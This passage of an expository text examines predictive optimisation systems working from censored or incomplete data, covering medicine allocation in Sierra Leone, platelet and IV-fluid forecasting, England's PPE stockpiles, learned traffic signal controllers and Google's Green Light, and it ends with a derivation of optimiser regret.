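Forecasts of medicine demand in Sierra Leone rely on censored and incomplete records from more than a thousand facilities. *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains* (Chung, Rostami and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to combine a learned forecast with an optimiser and tests it on past data from 1,040 of these facilities. The National Medical Supplies Agency began using a more developed version in 2023, and researchers have measured its effect in the field, which is rare for predictive optimisation systems in medical supply.

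The forecast uses monthly consumption figures that facilities have entered in a national database since January 2020. For the first allocation, each product at each facility had at most 37 monthly figures. The researchers removed entries whose stock figures did not add up and entries that consisted only of zeros. They also removed the highest and lowest 5% of values as possible typing errors. Outbreaks also produce unusually high values, so this last filter may well discard some of the few examples of an emergency in the data.

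To avoid learning from censored figures, the researchers used only months without a stock-out as training outcomes. They acknowledge that this causes covariate shift, because the months and facilities they kept differ systematically from those they excluded. The three-month example above suggests that the exclusion can also distort the relation between inputs and need. This happens if two months have identical inputs but only the one with higher need ends in a stock-out and is dropped.

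Their remedy is a second estimate of need that relies mostly on population:

estimated need = C · r · p,

where p is the number of people a facility serves, r is the share of women and children among them, and C is the average use of the product per person in that group. No official figures for p exist. The researchers used satellite images of vegetation to identify areas where people probably live, estimated travel times from these areas to the facilities, and added population counts from a public dataset. They then generated an artificial record from this formula for every facility and month, and trained the forecast on a weighted mix of real and artificial records. At a facility with few usable records of its own, the artificial ones pull the forecast towards the population estimate. Statisticians call this technique a catalytic prior.

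Population figures do not depend on whether a clinic ran out of stock, so the method can correct for poor records at a particular facility. But C still comes from past consumption. If a product was scarce nationwide, C is probably too low, and the population estimate would understate need everywhere.

The forecasting model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Chung and colleagues trained one forest for medicines and another for medical supplies, each on pooled data from all facilities. If malaria drug use rises in the rainy season at clinics with good records, the model can apply the same pattern to clinics with poor records. Like the single decision tree in the electricity example, a random forest cannot predict a value above the highest outcome in its training data. This limit matters little for a small clinic, because the data include much larger facilities,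 but it could make forecasts too low for the largest hospitals in an epidemic.

The optimiser handles one product at a time. It draws many possible values of each facility's need D from the forecast and chooses the deliveries a that minimise the average of

Σ max(D − a − s, 0),

where s is the stock already at the facility and the sum runs over all facilities. Total deliveries may not exceed the national stock. A surplus has no cost of its own in this formula, but a box that sits unused in one clinic is a box that another clinic could have given to a patient.

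The researchers add a step they call decision-aware learning. They first train an ordinary forecast and compute the allocation it would lead to. They then retrain the forecast, giving more weight to records from facilities likely to be short under that allocation. Their reasoning is that forecast errors at these facilities often change the best allocation, while errors at well-stocked ones rarely do.

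On past data held out of training, the full system left 98% less unmet demand than the Excel tool. The extra weighting accounted for little of this, since the system without it left only about 5% more unmet demand than the full system. These percentages may not hold in the field, because the researchers deliberately set supply levels low in the test and approximated total demand by total consumption, which stock-outs distort.

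### The trial in five districts

The government chose 5 of the 16 districts at random to receive allocations from the new system in the second quarter of 2023. The agency supplied the other 11 districts by its usual procedure, in quantities it had fixed beforehand, and the system allocated the remaining stock. Deliveries to clinics ran into July, partly because a presidential election delayed them in three of the districts.

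Censoring also makes it difficult to tell whether such a system works, because nobody recorded how much need went unmet in either group. Chung and colleagues compared the groups' consumption instead. Need is the sum of consumption and unmet need, so if the allocation does not change what patients need and staff do not hand out medicines wastefully, each extra box consumed reduces unmet need by one box. A difference in consumption between comparable groups can therefore show whether fewer patients went without, although consumption records alone cannot show how many did.

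The researchers used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. They weighted the facilities in the control districts so that their earlier consumption trend matched that of the treated districts, then compared how consumption changed in the two groups. The data covered 312 treated and 746 control facilities over five quarters. Consumption in the treated districts was an estimated 19% higher than it would have been without the system.

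The study's text gives p < 0.01 for this result, but its results table gives p < 0.05. The coefficient of 0.116 and standard error of 0.046 support the table, since they imply a p-value slightly above 0.01. They also imply a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 4% to 34% for the increase. The true uncertainty may be larger because the analysis treats each facility as a separate unit, whereas the government randomised whole districts and only five received the new system. An unrelated event that raised consumption throughout one district could therefore have affected the result.

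Several other comparisons gave similar estimates. The increase was 21% when the researchers compared facilities within 15 km of a district border with neighbours across it, and 18% when they compared products in the system with products that the agency allocated by existing methods. The second comparison also covered the first quarter of nationwide use. The researchers found no sign that clinics rationed their stock or gave out too much, and the estimate was still 16% after a cautious adjustment for such behaviour.

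Consumption rose by 36% at hospitals and larger health centres, but the 10% increase at small health posts was not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that some small posts lack the staff to use extra supplies, and on one visit they found a post closed for two days in a row. At facilities that had run out of something before the trial, consumption rose by 32%.

The 4.6% fall in stock-outs was also not statistically significant. The optimiser does not try to minimise the number of stock-outs, and the researchers argue that it shouldn't. A planner could keep that number low by sending nothing to a few busy hospitals and filling the shelves everywhere else.

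Agency managers and district pharmacists reviewed the allocations before they took effect. They saw the output in the format of the old Excel tool and could override it, for example when the data were out of date or they wanted a larger safety stock. They changed little. Agreement between deliveries and the system's recommendations was almost complete in Tonkolili and about 89% in Pujehun, the lowest of any district. The researchers attributed the lower agreement in some districts to logistics and communication problems. High agreement could mean that the recommendations were good or that reviewers seldom questioned them, and the trial did not test whether reviewers would have caught a bad recommendation.

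The government extended the system to all public facilities in the third quarter of 2023. It made no allocation in the fourth quarter because donors had not sent enough medicines. According to Penn Today, the system now covers more than 70 products and costs $30 a month to run. The article also mentions an attempted coup, a disease outbreak and a widespread power cut as disruptions to the country's medical supply. The trial covered a single round of deliveries, so its 19% result does not show how accurate the forecasts would be in such an emergency.

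Better records would help any forecasting method. The aid organisation Concern Worldwide reports that combining deliveries in Sierra Leone with supervision, spot checks and refresher training made stock data more accurate. Understaffed clinics tend to have both the worst records and the greatest need, and checking records lessens the resulting bias, which statistical methods can only partly correct.

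### Platelet forecasts as demand changes

Hospital records of platelet use are less censored, because a hospital that runs out usually gets more elsewhere. *Platelet Inventory Management with Approximate Dynamic Programming* (2023), a study of one of Hamilton's hospitals, explicitly assumes that every patient who needed platelets eventually received them, through an emergency order if necessary. Under this assumption, the recorded number of transfusions equals demand. The assumption is reasonable in normal times, but it would fail in a disaster that left every supplier in the region short of platelets.

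Schilling, Rickmann and colleagues (2022), in *Reduction of Platelet Outdating and Shortage by Forecasting Demand With Statistical Learning*, tested statistical-learning forecasts of platelet demand on eleven years of data from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. The hospital produces its own platelets and has to call in donors two days ahead. Staff had labelled many units that went to partner clinics as used in-house, partly because of changes in the inventory software. If left uncorrected, these labels would have overstated Aachen's own demand. The researchers checked the labels, corrected what they could and discarded fewer than 1% of the transfusion records.

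The researchers compared a linear regression that drops weak predictors with a neural network. Both used the numbers of patients in different departments, blood test results, recent transfusions and the day of the week. They retrained the models every 28 days and passed each forecast to a blood bank simulator, which set how many units to produce.

| | Hospital's actual record | Simulation with regression | Simulation with neural network |
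|---|---|---|---|
| Platelets wasted | 10.1% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Shortages | 6.5% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Demand at the hospital more than doubled, from 2,566 units transfused in 2008 to 5,891 in 2018. This is incremental drift, and the forecasts remained useful, presumably because regular retraining kept them close to the current level. Their average error for demand over the next two days was still about 25%, but forecasts do not have to be very accurate to reduce waste if the blood bank can correct its stock a few days later.

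Sudden changes are harder to handle. The Aachen data end before the pandemic, and the simulation assumes that emergency purchases always succeed. *Platelet demand forecasting based on the SARIMA model* describes a statistical time-series model that handles seasonal patterns well but struggles with sudden disruptions such as COVID-19. The model does not use machine learning, and its developers suggest adding it, along with real-time data, to make the model more adaptable. This suggestion still needs testing, because a machine-learning model would have had no earlier pandemic in its training data either.

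The Hamilton study shows a related weakness on ordinary days. Demand in 2018 averaged 19.3 units a day with a standard deviation of 7.4. With two years of training data, all five models' forecasts varied much less, with standard deviations of 3.1 to 4.4. Some of this difference is normal, because a forecast of average demand leaves out chance variation. But a hospital that orders exactly the forecast amount will run short on its busiest days unless it also keeps a reserve.

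Motamedi and colleagues also varied the length of the training data. With two years of records, models that used clinical information were more accurate than those that used only past demand. With eight years, the simplest model, which used only past demand, was nearly as good, even though the pattern of demand was less stable in the early years. The extra data seem to have helped, at least for forecasting a fairly typical year.

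Another approach is to switch between forecasting methods as demand changes. In *A robust autonomous method for blood demand forecasting*, Turkulainen, Wemelsfelder and colleagues note that no single method works everywhere and that a method's past success does not guarantee its future performance. They altered data on Finland's weekly demand for red blood cells so that a brief but marked change continued, then used the altered data to design rules by which software could choose a new method without supervision. This directly tests concept shift, although for red cells and in partly constructed data.

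Little evidence comes from blood banks that use a learned forecast to place orders. In a comparison with past data, an earlier model at Stanford appeared able to cut platelet waste from 10.3% to 3.2% without shortages. But Posit's *Forecasting Platelet Blood Bag Demand to reduce Inventory Wastage* (2020) reports that the blood centre had not put the resulting software into production, because people did not trust its accuracy. AABB's *AI and Data Sciences in Blood Banking* (2024) describes an automatic ordering system that avoided critical shortages in a simulation of one year's data. The Finnish Red Cross Blood Service's *Blood supply economy research* lists a forecasting model that the service uses, but for financial planning.

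### Protective equipment in England, 2020

When COVID-19 reached England, the government held two national stockpiles of protective equipment, one for a pandemic and one for disruption from leaving the European Union. The National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) found that together they held two weeks' supply or less of most types of equipment. The planners had prepared for influenza, and the pandemic stockpile contained no gowns. Distribution problems and a lack of local information made this stock harder to use.

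The forecast that failed here was a planning scenario. There is no evidence that a learned model set the size of the stockpile, so this case cannot be used to judge how well such a model would have done. It is still useful as an example of the data an emergency produces for training future models.

The BBC's *Covid* (2020), citing the audit, reported that the government bought 32 billion items between February and July 2020, about 25 times the 1.3 billion it bought in the same months of 2019. The Morning Star (2020), also citing the audit, reported that only 2.6 billion of those items, about 8%, had reached front-line organisations by July.

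A model fitted to the purchases would estimate that a pandemic multiplies demand by 25, while one fitted to the deliveries would estimate a factor of about two. Deliveries almost certainly understate demand, because stocks of most items were negligible in April and May, so front-line organisations could not receive more than had arrived. Purchases probably overstate it, because buyers were competing for scarce goods and trying to build up supplies. A 2022 follow-up by the National Audit Office examined what the health department was doing with equipment that it could not use as planned.

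The National Audit Office noted that many front-line workers reported shortages, while the government emphasised that health service providers had been able to get what they needed in time. Both could be true if a hospital had stock in the building but not on the ward. Purchase and delivery figures can't settle whether need went unmet, because they don't show how often someone went without a gown.

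### Intravenous fluids after Hurricane Helene, 2024

The pandemic changed both need and supply in England, while Hurricane Helene mainly changed supply in the US. In late September 2024, the hurricane flooded a Baxter factory in Marion, North Carolina, that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids (salt or sugar solutions given through a drip) used in US hospitals. The hurricane did not reduce how much fluid patients in the rest of the country needed.

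Healthcare Dive (2024) reported that Baxter, which was rationing its supply, raised the allocation of its most sought-after fluids on 9 October from 40% to 60% for direct customers and from 10% to 60% for distributors. Designated children's hospitals would receive 100% of their allocation of certain solutions and nutrition products. In a later letter to customers, Baxter said it gave priority to the fluids most critical to patient care, then considered customer usage and the availability of substitutes. People can apply such rules without machine learning, and there is no evidence that a learned model set the allocations.

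Hospitals adapted to the shortage by using less intravenous fluid. CIDRAP's *IV fluid shortages worsened by Hurricane Helene likely to linger* reported that many postponed non-urgent operations and gave patients electrolyte drinks instead. A CNN report listed by the American Hospital Association found that some emergency patients were half as likely to receive intravenous fluids as before the hurricane.

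Suppose a hospital normally uses 1,000 bags a week but receives only 400 during the shortage. Its records show 400 bags a week until rationing ends. A forecast fitted to the last three months would recommend ordering about 400, just as the factory was recovering and the hospital was rescheduling its postponed operations. The model would treat the drop as a concept shift, in which the same number of patients need fewer bags, even though the shortage caused it.

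Restoring the old figure of 1,000 could also be wrong. Some patients who received drinks instead of a drip may have done just as well, and doctors may keep the new practice. Others may have needed the drip and gone without. Consumption records cannot separate the two groups, so the hospital would need information on how the patients fared.

The shortage also lasted long enough to fill a large part of a model's recent data. Baxter's *Hurricane Helene Summary* reports that the factory returned to its earlier output just under five months after the storm. Some of the affected products were in short supply even before the hurricane, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Baxter Provides Update on North Carolina Mfg Facility Damaged by Hurricane Helene* (2024), so the months before it are also a doubtful baseline for those products. A hospital that wants to use its records from this period would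 have to mark the weeks of rationing, so that its model can treat each figure from those weeks as the least that patients could have needed. It would also have to allow for treatments that doctors have since changed permanently.

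## Traffic signal control and the limits of simulation

Like the clinics, road authorities have incomplete records. Their detectors count the cars that pass a point in the road but miss those stuck further back in a queue. Engineers train new signal controllers in simulators because they can't try thousands of bad settings on real drivers. A controller trained this way can fail on the street if traffic changes, as electricity demand did during Winter Storm Elliott, or if the simulator misrepresented traffic from the start.

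### What controllers measure and change

A traffic signal gives green to one group of movements at a time. Engineers call each turn a phase and a full round of phases a cycle. They can adjust the cycle length, the split (how much of the cycle each phase receives) and the offset (the delay between green at one junction and green at the next). They adjust the offset so that a group of cars can pass both junctions without stopping.

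The oldest signals repeat a fixed-time plan, which engineers calculate from car counts for each part of the day. According to the National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), most plans reflect typical traffic, and engineers update them periodically. A vehicle-actuated signal uses detectors, usually wire loops under the road surface, to adjust its timing based on whether cars are present.

Adaptive systems go further and keep recalculating the plan itself. The two most common are SCOOT (Split, Cycle and Offset Optimization Technique), from Britain, and SCATS (Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System), from Australia. Both date from the 1970s and follow rules that engineers wrote. The table compares them with a fixed plan and a learned controller. *Applicability of Adaptive Traffic Control Systems in Nevada's Urban Areas* (Zhao and Tian, 2011) describes SCOOT and SCATS, and *Towards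 Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Rodrigues and Azevedo, 2019) describes the learned controller.

| Controller | Measurement | Prediction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | None | None | None |
| SCOOT | Traffic at least 300 feet (91 m) before the stop line | Delays and stops on each stretch of road | Green time by 1 to 4 seconds, offset by 4, cycle by 4, 8 or 16 |
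| SCATS | Traffic at the stop line | No forecast of arrivals, only a calculation of how full the junction is | Cycle by up to 6 seconds (9 if traffic changes markedly), split by up to 4% of the cycle |
| Learned | Queue length in each lane | Total future score of each possible phase | Choice of phase every 10 seconds |

SCOOT's upstream detectors register cars before they reach the junction. SCATS doesn't detect cars this early, but its local controllers can end a phase early or skip it when nobody is waiting. Both systems change signal timings in small steps, which limits the harm from one bad measurement but means they take several cycles to adjust to a sudden change in traffic.

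Adaptive control has often worked well on real roads. Zhao and Tian list a London trial in which SCOOT cut travel time by 6% to 8% and delay by 19% compared with fixed-time plans. In the United States, SCATS improved travel times on an 11-signal road in Gresham, Oregon, but not on a 15-signal road in Cobb County, Georgia, where the evaluators concluded that an adaptive system could not improve on well-optimised plans. Few American cities have adopted adaptive control. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the traffic-control researcher Aleksandar Stevanovic estimates that 4% to 5% of US signals run in adaptive mode.

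### A diversion onto one lane

Suppose a lane discharges 1,800 cars an hour while its light is green, and the light is green for 30 seconds in every 90. The lane's capacity is

1,800 × 30/90 = 600 cars an hour,

which is enough for its usual demand of 500. Then a crash elsewhere, or a navigation app steering drivers away from a wildfire, raises demand to 800. In each cycle 20 cars now arrive and 15 leave, so the queue left at the end of the green grows by 5. After ten cycles, or 15 minutes, it holds 50 cars. At 7 metres per car, that is about 350 metres. If the previous junction is 200 metres back, the queue reaches it in about nine minutes and starts to block drivers who never meant to use this lane.

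A detector at the stop line counts 15 cars per cycle whether demand is 600 or 1,000 cars an hour, because only 15 can cross during each green. A clinic's records have a similar ceiling when stock runs out, because they show only what was dispensed.

A detector further upstream avoids this ceiling only until the queue covers it permanently, which takes three cycles at 91 metres. After that, cars cross the detector only as fast as the queue moves. If the road ahead is also blocked, the count falls close to zero, as it would on an empty road. A controller that forecasts from counts alone would then give the least green time to the lane with the longest queue. Loop detectors can also record the share of time a car is above them, which distinguishes a standing queue from an empty road but does not show whether the queue is 100 metres long or 350.

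Serving 800 cars an hour takes 40 seconds of green. SCATS can lengthen the green by at most 4% of the cycle, or 3.6 seconds, each cycle, so the green passes 40 seconds after three steps. By then the leftover queue would be about ten cars. This calculation assumes that the system detects the overload at once, that the other phases can spare ten seconds, and that the road ahead is clear enough for cars to use the extra green.

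Capacity can change as well as demand. The National Academies' manual cites data from Minnesota in which severe snowfall reduced the discharge rate from 1,800 to 1,600 cars an hour. In the example, this lowers capacity from 600 to 533 cars an hour. The Minnesota researchers also found that drivers lost about one more second at the start of each green, which lowers capacity further, to about 515. The usual 500 cars an hour would then use almost all of the lane's capacity. Severe snow can also make detectors less reliable.

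### How a controller learns in a simulator

Rodrigues and Azevedo trained their controller in AIMSUN, a commercial simulator that models the acceleration and braking of each car. They simulated one four-way junction with four lanes on each approach. They based its normal demand on detector counts taken between 7:00 and 11:00 on an undisturbed weekday at a real junction with the same layout.

Every ten seconds of simulated time, the controller receives the longest queue in each of the four phases and the time since each phase last had green. As in the design that Taschin and colleagues describe, a neural network scores the phases and the controller normally picks the highest. Early in training it picks at random up to half the time, so that it also gathers data on choices that look poor. The simulator then moves the cars forward and returns a score,

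score = Σ Q²(before) − Σ Q²(after),

where Q is the longest queue in a phase and the sum covers all phases. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would reward longer queues and is presumably a slip.) Because the formula squares the queues, one more car costs 21 points in a queue of ten but only 5 points in a queue of two. Training adjusts the network's estimates towards the scores that followed each choice.

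Each training experiment ran for up to 80 four-hour episodes, or 320 hours of traffic and more than 100,000 decisions. Even this much data can lack variety. If all 80 episodes simulate an ordinary weekday morning, the controller has no experience of a 350-metre queue.

### What simulators leave out

Driver behaviour is hard to simulate in an emergency. When a crash closes a road, drivers learn of it at different times, from the radio, a roadside sign, an app or the sight of the queue, and only some of them change route. *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies of learned controllers generally left rerouting out. One earlier extension to SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, did include it, but diverted every upstream vehicle that had the affected road on its route. A controller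 trained with that extension would learn to handle an empty road after a crash, when in reality there might be a long queue of drivers who didn't know about it.

Nguyen and colleagues built a platform called T-REX on top of SUMO to narrow this gap. It first models whether a driver knows about an incident, then calculates the probability that a driver who knows will choose another route. It also makes cars slow down when they come within stopping distance of the incident:

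distance in metres = 0.278 · V · 2.5 + 0.039 · V²/3.4,

where V is the speed in km/h, 2.5 is the reaction time in seconds and 3.4 is the braking rate in m/s². At 50 km/h, a car travels about 35 metres before the driver reacts and 29 metres while braking, so it starts to slow 63 metres away. Both constants are standard values for road design. Actual drivers differ in how quickly they react, and some slow down to look.

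Nguyen and colleagues report that most earlier incident models limited the effects to a single junction or stretch of road and also ignored queues spreading to neighbouring ones. A simulator with only one junction cannot show the 350-metre queue blocking the previous junction. T-REX covers whole networks, but it simplifies crashes. SUMO has no built-in way to simulate a crash, so T-REX places stationary vehicles across the lanes. If a car already occupies the spot, the software instantly moves it elsewhere.

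Simulated detectors count every car unless researchers deliberately make them fail. In the street, more than half of the loop detectors in one study for the Oregon Department of Transportation had performance problems. According to another report for the department, current tools find major failures by checking whether, and how often, a detector sends data, but have limited ability to judge the quality of that data. A loop that misses one car in five might well pass such a check.

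Control hardware can also hinder field trials. The Seattle Department of Transportation's *University District Transportation Technology & Safety Improvements* describes a pilot in which the city installed video software to detect surges of pedestrians. Installation went well, but the signal controller could not process several systems at once, and the city could not carry out a full evaluation.

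### Demand surges and incidents

Rodrigues and Azevedo tested their controller in five scenarios besides normal traffic. One reduced demand by 30%. Two simulated a large event north of the junction. In the first, traffic towards the event doubled for two hours, and in the second, traffic away from it rose to two and a half times the usual level. The last two scenarios represented incidents on one approach. They compared the controller with a fixed-time plan with optimised settings and a vehicle-actuated controller with AIMSUN's default settings. The table gives average travel times in seconds per kilometre at the end of training.

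| Scenario | Fixed-time | Actuated | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal traffic | 341 | 300 | 202 |
| Low demand | 220 | 171 | 168 |
| Before an event | 380 | 304 | 238 |
| After an event | 414 | 319 | 306 |
| Approach closed | 311 | 227 | 197 |
| Lanes partly blocked | 402 | 324 | 258 |

The learned controller was fastest in every row, but its lead over the actuated one shrank from 33% in normal traffic to 4% after an event. Part of the lead may also be due to nobody having tuned the actuated controller for this junction. A second learned design, which could lengthen or shorten a green by five seconds at the end of each cycle, did much worse. It was slower than the fixed plan in low demand, after an event and with an approach closed, so learning in a simulator does not guarantee a good controller.

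The closed-approach scenario is a weak test of an emergency. The researchers simulated it by removing all traffic from that direction for two hours, and travel times in the table fell below those for normal traffic. On a real street, many of those drivers would have used another approach. The partial blockage, which occupied 50 metres of the left-most lanes for two hours, was more realistic.

Each learned controller in the table was trained on the same scenario it was tested on. The researchers also trained a controller only on normal traffic and tested it in the after-event and partial-blockage scenarios. Its average travel times were much longer and varied widely from run to run. In the partial blockage, the worst cases were almost three times as long as those of the controller trained on incidents.

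With retraining, a controller that had first trained on 40 episodes of normal traffic adapted to the after-event scenario within a couple of episodes. But each episode lasts four hours and contains the whole two-hour surge, so on a real street the concert traffic would have cleared before the controller adapted. Rodrigues and Azevedo recommend including surges and incidents in training before deployment.

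T-REX casts doubt on how widely that advice applies. Nguyen and colleagues compared several types of learned controller on synthetic and real road networks. The platform can randomize an incident's location, number of blocked lanes, start time and duration. They found that training with incidents did not improve performance in later incidents unless the controller had explicit information about those incidents.

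The two findings are compatible. In the 2019 experiments, the incident always affected the same approach during the same two hours, so the controller could learn one suitable response. When incidents vary, the same queue may need more green time if demand is high and less if a crash has closed the road beyond the junction. A controller that receives only queue data cannot tell these cases apart, even if it is trained on more incidents.

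Controllers that worked independently at each junction learned fast and did well in stable traffic, but their performance dropped sharply during incidents. Those with a higher level that coordinates several junctions took longer to train but tended to be steadier in large, irregular networks. No method was best on every measure. All of this evidence comes from a simulator, and Nguyen and colleagues describe learned signal control as largely undeployed in real cities.

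Adaptive systems also have trouble with surges. Zhao and Tian connected the actual SCATS software to a simulation of ten junctions on Boulder Highway in Las Vegas and compared SCATS with an optimised time-of-day plan. SCATS reduced delay when demand exceeded capacity at the key junctions, and it handled lasting traffic growth from a new development better than the plan did. It brought no improvement in the special-event scenario, and they suggest it may be unable to react to sudden changes in volume.

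### Failed detectors

Rodrigues and Azevedo simulated a failed detector as one that reports a queue of zero. This is a demanding test, because the controller receives a plausible number instead of an error message. In their first scenario, each working detector had a 1% chance of failing at every step, and each failed one had a 5% chance of recovering. In the long run, the share out of order is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) ≈ 17%,

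with an average failure of 20 steps. A second scenario kept this share but made failures last ten times as long. In a third, one detector failed for two hours. The researchers ran each scenario twice, once with failures in single lanes and once with failures that wiped out all the data for a phase.

They also tested dropout, a training technique that disconnects random parts of the neural network so that it doesn't depend too much on any one input. With working detectors, travel times had been 202 seconds per kilometre under the learned controller and 300 under the actuated one.

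| Failure | Without dropout | With dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Short, single lanes | 315 | 222 |
| Short, whole phases | 355 | 286 |
| Long, single lanes | 259 | 233 |
| Long, whole phases | 437 | 281 |
| One lane for two hours | 223 | 215 |
| One phase for two hours | 241 | 234 |

Dropout helped in every case, and most when failures were long and affected whole phases. With those failures, the controller without dropout was considerably slower than a fixed-time plan, which took 341 and needs no detectors. Failures in single lanes did less harm because the controller uses only the longest queue in each phase, so a false zero from one lane makes no difference if another lane in the phase has a longer queue.

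The researchers conclude that their controller significantly outperforms an actuated controller with perfect detectors, even when its own detectors are failing. With dropout, the averages support this conclusion. In the hardest case, however, the results varied so much between runs (an average of 281 with a standard deviation of 31) that the lead over the actuated controller's 300 is uncertain. These controllers had also been trained with detector failures. A controller trained without such failures was unreliable and sometimes extremely slow.

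Zhao and Tian tested SCATS in a milder way. They deleted detectors from the Boulder Highway simulation but kept at least one for each movement or approach. Removing them in the northbound direction alone changed SCATS's delay on the northbound route by no more than 6% either way. Removing them in both directions had a larger effect on the same route:

| Demand, compared with the weekday evening peak | Change in delay, SCATS | Change in delay, time-of-day plan |
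|---|---|---|
| 50% | +3.0% | +6.9% |
| 75% | +9.5% | +10.0% |
| 100% | +16.0% | −5.6% |
| 125% | +27.5% | −4.9% |
| 150% | +10.9% | −17.0% |

Travel under the time-of-day plan got faster at high demand because main-street traffic kept its allotted green time regardless of the detectors. Zhao and Tian suggest that main-street traffic may even have gained green time if the signals skipped or shortened left-turn phases for cars they no longer detected, which would have made left-turning drivers wait longer.

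Losing some detectors weakened SCATS, but across the whole network it still outperformed the plan, which largely ignores detectors, in heavy traffic. At 125% of peak demand, average delay was 95 seconds with SCATS and 117 seconds with the plan. At 100%, the plan did better, with an average delay of 82 seconds compared with 89 for SCATS.

There is little evidence on wider failures. Zhao and Tian state in their summary that SCATS performed poorly when detectors failed on both the main and side streets, but in the body of their report they describe the results as similar to those for partial failures and omit the figures. They did not simulate a total failure because the model could not reproduce the flashing or uncoordinated signals that result in the field. They also did not test the protections in street equipment, such as conflict monitors and fixed-time fallback plans.

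### Green Light in Boston and Seattle

Google's Green Light is a more modest use of machine learning that cities have applied on real streets. It recommends small changes to existing signal plans and leaves the city in control of the signals. The American Planning Association (2024) reported that Seattle was the first North American city to try it and paid nothing for it.

Google Research's *Green Light* describes software that uses the movements of phones running Google Maps to infer how long a junction's cycle is, how the phases share it and whether the junction is coordinated with its neighbours. The software then models the usual pattern of stops and waiting times and looks for a better timing. City engineers can accept or reject the proposal on a dashboard. If they accept, they enter the new timing with their own tools, which can take as little as five minutes. An impact report follows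 two weeks later.

A typical proposal is to take five seconds from one phase and give them to another. An engineer with authority over the signals must approve each change before it takes effect. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, says in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the software sometimes infers the wrong phases at complicated junctions, and an engineer who knows the junction can notice the mistake. He adds that engineers can consider things the software leaves out, such as when a longer cycle near a train station might help cars but would make a much larger number of pedestrians wait.

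Some cities reject many proposed changes to signal timing. Transport for Greater Manchester told Scientific American that its engineers often ignored such proposals because they had deliberately timed signals to favour buses or discourage traffic through residential areas. Software that only tries to reduce stops for cars would classify both choices as inefficiencies.

The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that the city had changed 114 junctions since April 2024. INRIX, a traffic-data company, evaluated the effects with the city. In the project's second phase, delay fell by 13.5% on average and unnecessary stops by 20%. The largest reduction in delay was 24%, at a junction in Charlestown, after engineers coordinated it better with neighbouring junctions.

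In a later account covering more than a quarter of Boston's 900 signal-controlled junctions, Franklin-Hodge reports a similar average reduction in delay, 13%, and says that the city reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they brought no improvement or made matters worse. It is unclear whether the 13% includes these locations. If it covers only the changes the city kept, and the reversed ones count as zero, the recommendations reduced delay by about 9% on average.

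Both averages compare traffic before and after a change, and neither account mentions a control group of similar, unchanged junctions. The software selects junctions where it predicts a large benefit, often after a period of heavy congestion, and some of those would probably have improved anyway. The size of the improvement also depends on how good the previous signal timing was. Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that he gives little weight to the 20% to 30% improvements from his own similar system, because the town that tested it had fixed-time plans based on old traffic counts.

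Google's figures of up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions are weaker evidence than INRIX's measurements. Both figures come from early data on coordinated junctions, and the emissions figure is a model estimate that treats all traffic as one type of vehicle. Google told Scientific American that it had chosen test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, trams and busy pedestrian crossings, so its results may not apply to junctions that have them.

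In Seattle, the first test covered five junctions, and the city reversed one of the changes. According to GeekWire's *Google's Project Green Light uses AI to improve traffic flow, cut emissions*, the new timing reduced congestion in one direction but did not benefit the junction overall. This can happen, for example, if five extra seconds of green saved 3 seconds for each of 600 drivers an hour on one road but delayed each of 300 drivers an hour on the other by 8 seconds. Total delay would then rise by 600 seconds an hour.

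Seattle's engineers had approved that change, and Boston's had approved the third that they later reversed. Engineers could reject visibly wrong proposals in review, but they needed measurements from the street to find those that looked reasonable and didn't work. The Seattle Department of Transportation lists the ability to monitor a change and reverse it among the project's benefits.

Measurements at one junction can miss harm elsewhere. Franklin-Hodge notes that Green Light coordinates neighbouring signals but does not analyse whole corridors or networks. A change that speeds up one junction can move the queue to another with less room, where it blocks cross traffic. At some junctions, timing that seemed improvable turned out to be the result of a broken detector or a wrongly configured plan. Accepting a new timing would have worked around the fault without repairing it.

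A two-week wait for an impact report is acceptable for routine retiming, because a poor plan does limited damage in that time, but it is far too long for a crash or an evacuation. Boston's Traffic Management Center handles changes within the day, typically making more than 1,000 real-time signal adjustments a month.

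## How an optimiser turns forecast error into a bad decision

A forecast in a predictive optimisation system affects people only through the plan it leads to, so it needs to be tested by that plan's results. Boston's engineers used a similar test when they kept or reversed a new signal timing according to the delay it caused on the street. A larger forecast error doesn't always do more harm, because some large errors leave the plan unchanged while some small ones lead to a completely different plan.

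### Regret

Suppose a plan w lists how many of the depot's trucks take each road, and c lists what a trip on each road really costs. The depot has only a forecast of these costs, ĉ. If w(ĉ) is the cheapest plan under the forecast costs and w(c) the cheapest under the true ones, then

regret = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c),

where the dot means multiplying each number of trucks by the matching cost and adding up the results. Both terms use the true costs, because those are what the depot pays.

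Suppose an optimiser sends a truck along whichever of two roads has the lower forecast cost. The main road always costs 100, and the hill road will cost 105 tomorrow. If the forecast for the hill road is 98, it is only 7 too low, but the optimiser picks the hill road and the trip costs 5 more than necessary, which is a regret of 5. If the forecast is 205, it is 100 too high, but the optimiser still picks the main road, so there is no regret.

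A short derivation shows which errors can matter. The optimiser picks w(ĉ) because no other plan is cheaper under the forecast, so ĉ·w(ĉ) ≤ ĉ·w(c). Combining this with the definition gives

regret ≤ (c − ĉ)·(w(ĉ) − w(c)).

The second bracket is zero for any road that both plans use equally. If both routes cross the same bridge, an error in the bridge's forecast cost cancels out, however large it is. Regret can arise only if the forecast is too low for some part of the chosen plan or too high for some part of the plan it displaced.

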